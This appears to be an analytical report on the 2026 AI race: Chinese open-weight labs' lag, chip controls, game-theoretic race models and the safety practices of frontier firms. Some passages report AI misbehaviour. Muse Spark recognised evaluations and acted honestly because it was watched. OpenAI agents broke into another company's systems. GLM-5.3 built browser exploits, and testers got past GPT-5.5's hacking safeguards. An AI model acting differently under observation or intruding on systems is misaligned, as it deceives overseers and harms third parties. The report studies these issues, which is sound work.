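Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent train models, own data centers and run large consumer businesses, as Google and Meta do. Huawei matters mainly as a maker of AI chips. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) are younger companies that focus on models.

Willison (2026), a developer who blogs about new models, recorded most of the releases below. The revenue figures are annualized estimates for September from Epoch AI research, which 张 summarizes in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

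| Company | Recent large model | Weights | AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao | Offers it through its app and cloud | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max, July 2026 | Announced as open | $2.4 billion |
| Tencent | Hy4 Preview, August 2026 | Open | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Open | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Open since November | $1.0 billion |
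| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813, August 2026 | Open | $1.0 billion |

Zhipu had also released GLM-5.4 by November 23, according to Willison. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they leave out what AI adds to advertising and shopping. Estimates for the small labs are rough. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts DeepSeek's revenue at only $500 million.

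The small labs rely on the large firms much as Anthropic relies on Amazon and Google. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* describes Zhipu and another lab, MiniMax, as major customers for the large firms' computing power. Alibaba also owns part of Moonshot. Its annual report for the year to March 2024 put the stake at about 36 percent, though later funding rounds have probably reduced it. DeepSeek is more independent. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its early work, and DeepSeek is now preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, with a reported valuation of $74 billion.

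These companies can reverse their decision to publish weights. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May, but announced two months later that Qwen 3.8 Max would be open. Willison relays analyst Ben Thompson's theory that a speech by Xi Jinping in favor of open source influenced the decision. If so, a change in the Chinese government's position could also end the releases.

### How far behind they are

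*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparing models over several years. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had been released.

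Moonshot was a little closer to the leaders than this. It began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out. On Artificial Analysis's main index that day, the model was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, according to Willison. For a few weeks, by one broad measure, a Chinese startup had a better public model than OpenAI or Google. Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in November.

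Other general measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 study. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. The gap may be wider still in practical work. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tested six models on its staff's work, the open-weight ones had trouble even with well-defined tasks.

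All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were at a certain level, and the followers may need more or less time than that to reach the leaders' current level. On Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2 is at 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that score. Raschka also notes that the leading labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

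### Why the lag in cybersecurity looks twice as long

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on the cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 160, the highest of the open-weight models. Its score fell between those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

Much of the difference from Raschka's three months comes from the date. Epoch AI published its result on October 16, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared and almost three weeks before anyone could download it. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when its weights came out on July 27. The general lag on October 16 was therefore at most 176 days, or nearly six months, and it was shorter if GLM-5.3 or another open-weight model had passed Kimi K3 by then. Still, a large part of the apparent contrast between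 general ability and hacking could come from comparing an October figure with a December one.

The subject, hacking, probably accounts for some of the rest. When Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. A company that was behind but kept pace in most subjects could have fallen further behind in hacking. Barry's comparison also includes Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never opened to the public, while Raschka counts only public models. This makes little difference, because GPT-5.5 was public and also scored higher than GLM-5.3.

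The size of the gap also depends on the task. AISI's July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well on short, specific hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these long tests. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, which suggests that the gap in cybersecurity was narrowing, at least until the leaders' jump in April.

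### Limits on chips

China has little of the world's AI compute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 10 percent has gone to China since 2022 and 72 percent to the United States. Epoch AI's ownership estimates put the Chinese share at just over 5 percent. These shares imply that China had 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about as many as OpenAI alone was using.

Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Rhodium Group expects them to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for data centers in the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their operations and investments, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in.

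Chinese labs have got around the shortage partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 targets this practice by requiring licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro had already been released by then, so any effect on Chinese models will show up in 2027.

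Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Longer gaps would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. For example, a model released three months behind the frontier would be nine months behind after six months without a better one from the same lab, for an average lag of six months. After a year, it would be 15 months behind, for an average of nine.

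This calculation is too pessimistic for China as a whole, because other labs release models in between and Moonshot also releases smaller updates. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Moonshot's forecast also depends on a complete cutoff, which a licensing rule may not produce.

Some hardware has reached China despite earlier controls. According to Stewart, Chinese trade records show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, but Malaysia's records show only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though the trade data can't prove it.

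The United States is also trying to stop Chinese labs from training on the output of American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accuse six Chinese companies of doing this, but that analysts say it isn't the only explanation for their progress. Enforcement is difficult because collecting a model's answers looks much like ordinary use. Willison also describes resellers who help buyers avoid geographic restrictions.

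### What efficiency and domestic chips can make up for

The best argument that Chinese labs will keep up is that they have already done so with far fewer chips. Li (2026) estimates in *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train.

Epoch AI's figures for individual models show the same pattern. It estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many, to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5 and took perhaps 86 times as much computation to train. Epoch AI labels its computation estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, so the ratios could be well off. Kimi K2.5 also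 came out about six months after the American models, when the methods were better known.

That delay limits how much efficiency can help. A follower can skip experiments that the leader had to pay for, and may learn directly from the leader's output, but neither advantage helps it get ahead. The leaders can also use any efficient method that a Chinese lab publishes, on far more chips. Cheap training therefore helps explain how Moonshot stays within a few months of Anthropic, but it is weaker grounds for predicting that Moonshot will overtake it.

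Chip supply was improving before the November rule. Rhodium Group reports that China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, was producing more and that Nvidia had begun shipping its H200 chips to China in August. The large firms don't benefit equally. Alibaba designs its own chips and has more access to foreign data centers, whereas Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because it couldn't get enough chips.

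Open weights also ease the chip shortage, because other companies use their own chips to serve the model. 张 reports an estimate that only about 8 percent of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. DeepSeek can therefore devote more than 70 percent of its compute to training.

### More sellers than builders

Giving away the weights costs a lab much of its revenue. On August 26 Zhipu released a small model, GLM-5.3 Flash, and began selling access to it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many hosting firms compete. A day later, twelve rivals were offering the same model. By September 15 there were 26, eight of them charging less than Zhipu. Zhipu's share of the model's use fell from 88 to 22 percent in 20 days. Measured by use, the effective number of competitors selling the model rose from about 1.3 to as many as 14, if the 26 rivals divided the rest evenly, though Zhipu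 was still the only company able to build it.

Moonshot is trying to collect more of the revenue that other companies earn from hosting its model. Its license for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement. 张 cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting the model. It is unclear whether courts would enforce such a license, because there is no settled law on whether anyone owns a copyright in model weights.

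Because of these releases, customers have to rely on the leaders for a given capability for only a matter of months. According to Fortune (2026), startups and Fortune 500 companies have begun using Chinese models to control their AI budgets. The largest models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, still need a data center, but smaller ones are catching up with the leaders' cheap products. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a good laptop, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the Artificial Analysis index.

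Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations depend on frontier AI remaining scarce. American businesses still put only 4 percent of their model spending into open-weight models, so they evidently pay a great deal to be a few months ahead.

Dangerous capabilities spread the same way. In an Anthropic test that Willison quotes, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview four months earlier because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI then had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that hadn't yet reached users. The model built working attacks on six recent Firefox versions for about $1,000 each, though it failed against Chrome. Zhipu can't withdraw the model because anyone may already have a copy.

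How soon this happens depends mostly on a handful of Chinese labs. If chip controls or a decision in Beijing stopped their releases, the best downloadable models would come from American companies such as Amazon, whose Ergo was about six months behind on December 3. The leaders' head start would then roughly double.

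## What formal models of a race say about the number of competitors

Chinese labs add to the number of companies near the frontier. In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, more competitors make the race more dangerous as long as no team knows who is ahead. Once everyone knows, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, so a close race between two teams can be more dangerous than a race among five with a clear leader.

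### Five teams or two

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

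A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When μ is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, so teams gain little by cutting corners.

If no team knows any skill level, including its own, all teams are in the same position. They settle on a safety level that no team would gain by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium). To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

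The team's chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, a team is less likely to be near the front, but a team near the front is more likely to have someone just ahead of it. These two effects cancel when skills are evenly spread. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ.

The team also has something to lose. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

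s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1.

The paper reaches the same result. With μ = e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Cutting corners improves a team's chances of winning equally in both races. But a team with four rivals would seldom have won anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier.

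Reducing the number of teams doesn't always improve safety. If μ is 5 and e is 1, for example, even five teams choose complete safety, so merging them into two couldn't make them any safer.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

Now suppose every team knows every skill level. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in skill over the second team, and let s be the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it let the leader win, it would get s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

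s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, so it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which doesn't contain n. With e at 1, a lead of 0.1 means a 90 percent chance of disaster whether there are two teams or five. Five teams with a leader 0.4 ahead have a 60 percent chance of disaster, so they are safer than two teams 0.1 apart.

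The chance of disaster also depends on which team leaves the race. Suppose three teams have skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The chance of disaster is 90 percent, and it stays there if the weakest team leaves. If the second team leaves instead, the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied on the Epoch index in November 2026, so by this reasoning Meta or SpaceX could leave the race without making the leaders more careful.

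The number of teams still matters indirectly, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together in a larger field. The table shows this for μ = e = 1.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if no skills are known | Average chance if all skills are known | Chance that the lead is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 19% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 41% |

The average lead is μ/(n + 1), so the average chance of disaster in the third column is 1 − 1/(n + 1), which matches the paper's general formula. Going from five teams to two lowers the risk by 30 percentage points when nobody knows the skill levels, but by only 17 points when everybody knows them.

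In a middle case, where each team knows only its own skill, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the paper's formula gives a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

### Luck and followers who gamble

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If one state's skill minus safety exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is

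1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches Δ/e, as in the original model. When m is low, two evenly matched rivals gain much less by cutting corners, so a tie is less dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one and developers are confident about what more effort will achieve. That describes much of frontier AI, where labs use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. But Google's long delay with Gemini 3.5 Pro suggests luck still matters.

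Luck also gives a team that is behind a reason to gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows by chance over time. Each can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. A disaster harms both, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is very weak, the follower waits, and catching up would make the race more dangerous, as in the original model. But a hostile follower that is fairly close behind may deploy a risky version because it has little other chance of winning. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk. A larger lead is therefore not always safer, and a company a few months behind could be more dangerous than one that is level with the leader or years behind.

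Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. People who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. They also chose it more often after their opponent had.

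The finding about falling behind is tentative. The researchers had planned to test whether people took fewer risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 90 percent instead of 60, and found no difference. They examined the effect of race position only afterward, and it was statistically significant in one of their two fullest analyses (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113). The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

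### Races with more than one decision

Companies can change course during a race, so its length matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models teams working through many rounds toward a large final prize, with smaller rewards along the way. Unsafe teams work v times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability p.

In a short race, the final prize matters most. If all teams are unsafe, they reach it v times as fast but have a probability p of losing it. They would all do better to be safe if v(1 − p) < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/v.

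But a team that copies whatever has worked best for others may choose to be unsafe. An unsafe team takes the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. A safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If both kinds of rival are equally common, a safe team does better on average only when 1/2 is greater than 3/2 × v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

With v at 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, the teams would all be better off if every team were safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe. Below 33 percent, the teams as a group gain more from speed than they lose from the risk. This result counts only the benefits to the teams, so it is a poor guide if a failure would also harm outsiders. Han and colleagues found that adding teams mainly moves the upper threshold. In a long race, the smaller rewards matter more and safe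 teams usually do better, so the expected length of the race can matter more than the number of teams.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits, can happen only while the best AI is ahead of safety research.

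Suppose profits would grow at a rate a if both companies raced. If both kept pace with safety research instead, profits would grow at ga. Racing adds (1 − g)a to growth but exposes both companies to a yearly disaster risk λ. With a constant risk, they are therefore better off slowing down together when

λ > (1 − g)a.

If racing would increase profits by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half the top speed, both competitors should slow down once the risk is above 10 percent a year.

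Each company must still expect the other to slow down too. When the risk is low, both race. At intermediate levels, both may race or both may slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. When the risk is high enough, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. A company with a lead can also pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

By contrast, players in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) race no matter how large the possible catastrophe is. In that model, whoever is first gets a sizeable advantage, and every player suffers the catastrophe no matter who causes it. The difference in results depends heavily on whether a company that slows down can catch up later or has lost for good.

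The models also differ on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In the original model, the race is safest when nobody knows the skill levels, because learning that a rival is close only gives a team a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes it harder to slow down, since a company can build up a hidden lead before its rival responds. Their model lets a company respond to a rival's restraint with its own, which is impossible in the original because each team chooses only once. AI companies make new choices every few months, so the later model fits them better. But they can't see one another's unreleased systems, and in the later model that kind of secrecy makes slowing down harder.

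Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary protections in place, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from stricter measures that it will follow only if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This approach is a reasonable response to the incentives in these models, but if every company adopted it, none would have to take the stricter measures first.

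### Whether close rivals speed up progress

Economists have studied races for patents and new products since the 1970s. They found that competition can speed up innovation, but that companies far behind may become discouraged and stop trying. As Fernández Domingos and Han note, Aghion and colleagues described this relationship in 2005 as an inverted U, with the most innovation at a middle level of competition.

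In an example from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company gains more from progress when its rival is close. Two companies divide a market according to how advanced their technology is, and the market grows as the technology improves. With one set of values from the paper, a company tied with its rival increases its profits at a rate of 0.8 per unit of progress. If the company is at level 2 and its rival is at 0, the rate is only 0.42, because the company already has most of the market.

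In this example, the risk of disaster rises as the technology advances. If the rival never gets started, the company stops at about level 1.9, where the added risk outweighs the added profit. Two evenly matched companies continue to about level 3.5 if each can see when the other stops. Competitive pressure speeds up innovation, but it also makes both companies accept more risk. The argument that companies will stop by a certain point also holds for more than two, provided each can see when the others stop. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium.

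The number of companies has a more direct effect in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In the model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, the companies put more of them into speed, and the chance of disaster rises. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect building the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so dropping out would only take away their chance of winning (UChicago Harris, 2026).

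Under this model, extra resources always speed up development, but they make it safer only when there are fewer companies than that critical number. AI labs' compute grew three- to nearly sixfold in 2025, so it would be useful to know whether five large labs are above or below the critical number.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing companies release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, but that they may also hold back to learn from a rival's mistakes, in which case too few enter the market.

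### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

The original model has one winner, but several AI companies now earn billions of dollars, and about half of the businesses on Ramp that pay for AI buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An essay in Lawfare argues that the race has no finish line, that rivals quickly copy AI advances, and that the first company to move has little to keep customers from leaving. If so, losing the lead harms a company far less than the model assumes, and companies have less reason to cut corners. Self-improving AI could change this if it gave one company a lead that no other company could close.

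If a race can have several winners, several companies can also cause a disaster. In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which the loser's precautions count too. Both sides choose half as much safety as in the winner-only case if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, enmity is at its maximum, and neither side knows its own skill. Each side now bears some of the risk from the other's carelessness, so its own care achieves less. This is a reason to track the number of companies even when the leader is far ahead, especially if followers publish model weights, which they can't take back.

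Nor does the original model include customers or regulators who punish unsafe behavior. Suppose they cost a team f for each unit of safety it gives up, whether or not it wins. In the case where nobody knows the skill levels, cutting safety by ε now costs ε/n + εf, and the equilibrium becomes

s = μ(1/n + f)/e, up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = e = 1, five teams facing a moderate penalty (f = 0.3) choose a safety level of 0.5, the same as two teams without a penalty. The penalty can therefore increase safety as much as removing three of the five teams would.

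Companies may face such penalties, but the penalties are probably weak. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) says that customers or the fear of costly regulation could make safety profitable, but that fierce competition may outweigh this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of the possible harms fall on people other than the customer, and a company that delays a model for more testing may lose business to a less cautious rival. Customers are more likely to punish a company whose model deletes their files than one whose model helps someone else carry out an attack.

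AI companies also own shares in their rivals and supply them with chips, which should reduce enmity. Google owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic. If two rivals each held such a stake in the other and cared only about profit, their enmity, e, would fall from 1 to about 0.87. With μ at 1 and neither rival knowing its own skill, the chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 42 percent. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the closest public models, don't own shares in each other or supply each other with chips.

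A leader could also offer a rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a follower that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is in a middle range. A chip supplier can make a similar offer, and can stop deliveries if the other side breaks the deal. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic will allow this from early 2027, though at a high cost to SpaceX.

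## Safety practice at the leaders and at the firms behind them

A company that falls behind may be tempted to spend less on safety, but the leading company has stronger and possibly more dangerous models. There is some evidence for both worries in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google get better safety grades than the companies behind them, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July.

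### What the eight companies publish

A frontier safety framework is a company's published rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities and for responding when a model has them. A safety report, often called a system card or model card, gives the test results for one model. Outside testers include the British government's AISI and the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In the table, a dash means that the practice isn't established for the company's recent models, though the company may still do it.

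| Company | Safety framework | Safety reports | Outside tests before or around release | Evaluators inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | System cards and Risk Reports | METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | METR, since October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | System cards | AISI, GPT-5.5; METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Four organizations, agreed in November 2026 |
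| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | – | – | – |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1; full report promised for Muse Wonder | Apollo Research, Muse Spark | – |
| SpaceX | Yes | Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | – | – |
| Amazon | Published one in 2025 | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | Published one in 2025; draft code of conduct, 2026 | – | – | – |
| Apple | – | – | – | – |

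Only Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed programs for evaluators inside the company, so the two-company claim holds on that item. Google's dashes apply to Gemini 4. For earlier models, Google received the same risk assessment grade as Anthropic and OpenAI in the AI Safety Index described below.

Outside testing can leave questions open. AISI took six hours of expert work to find a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against requests for help with hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final model and its unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

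Of the companies behind the leaders, Meta has the fullest public record. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* runs to more than 150 pages. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the three catastrophic risks in Meta's framework: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over the model. Meta concluded that Muse Spark wasn't autonomous enough to be hard to control. But Apollo Research, which tested a version from shortly before launch, found that Muse Spark recognized that it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. The model sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it, so good behavior in those tests is weak evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

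Meta was slower to document Muse Wonder. The October announcement has a section headed "Safety at the Frontier", but sales began before the full safety report was out.

SpaceX's record is thinner. xAI, the SpaceX unit that makes Grok, judged in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that the model posed a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. That model is more than a year old, and its assessment provides little evidence about the risks of Grok 4.6 or its successors.

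Microsoft has concentrated on how its future models should behave. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence yet on whether its models will follow it. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

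Amazon, Microsoft and Apple also offer products built on other companies' models, whose developers do much of the safety testing. This testing provides weaker assurance for Apple because it changed what it got from Google, and tests of Gemini don't show how Apple's own models behave after further training.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected public documents, news reports and test results up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including Robert Trager, who co-wrote several of the race models described earlier, then graded the companies.

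Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The table shows the overall results and three of the six domains.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
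|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| xAI (SpaceX) | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

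OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C, but its score was only 0.02 points short of a C+. The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is the 0.69 points between Google and Meta, so Google and the two companies above it form a leading group. Even those three did badly on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index depends on what companies disclose, and the Institute acknowledges that it can't check their claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. A company that does careful work in private can therefore score worse than one that describes mediocre work in detail. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu answered the survey, and they took the top five places. Answering probably raised their scores, though companies with more to show may also have been more willing to answer.

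Outsiders can't reconstruct the grades either, because the individual marks are confidential and the experts used no fixed weights. On two indicators, companies also get credit for cooperating or agreeing with the Institute itself: answering the survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement, organized by the Institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. These two probably matter little, because they are among ten indicators in one of six domains and, with equal weights, would make up about 3 percent of the overall score.

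eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. They are better read as grades for a company's preparation and openness. The index also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, and its evidence ends before the July break-in and the arrival of evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

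In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. The two companies have kept their promises to different degrees.

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and time | Subject | Main limit on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
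| METR | Anthropic | Six people, from October | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | – | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
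| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | Problems in training, found by studying the inner workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on October 15 and named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators. METR's staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

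METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster, so competition directly reduced what the public could learn. METR could say where redactions affected its findings, but readers still have to trust its judgment on the hidden evidence.

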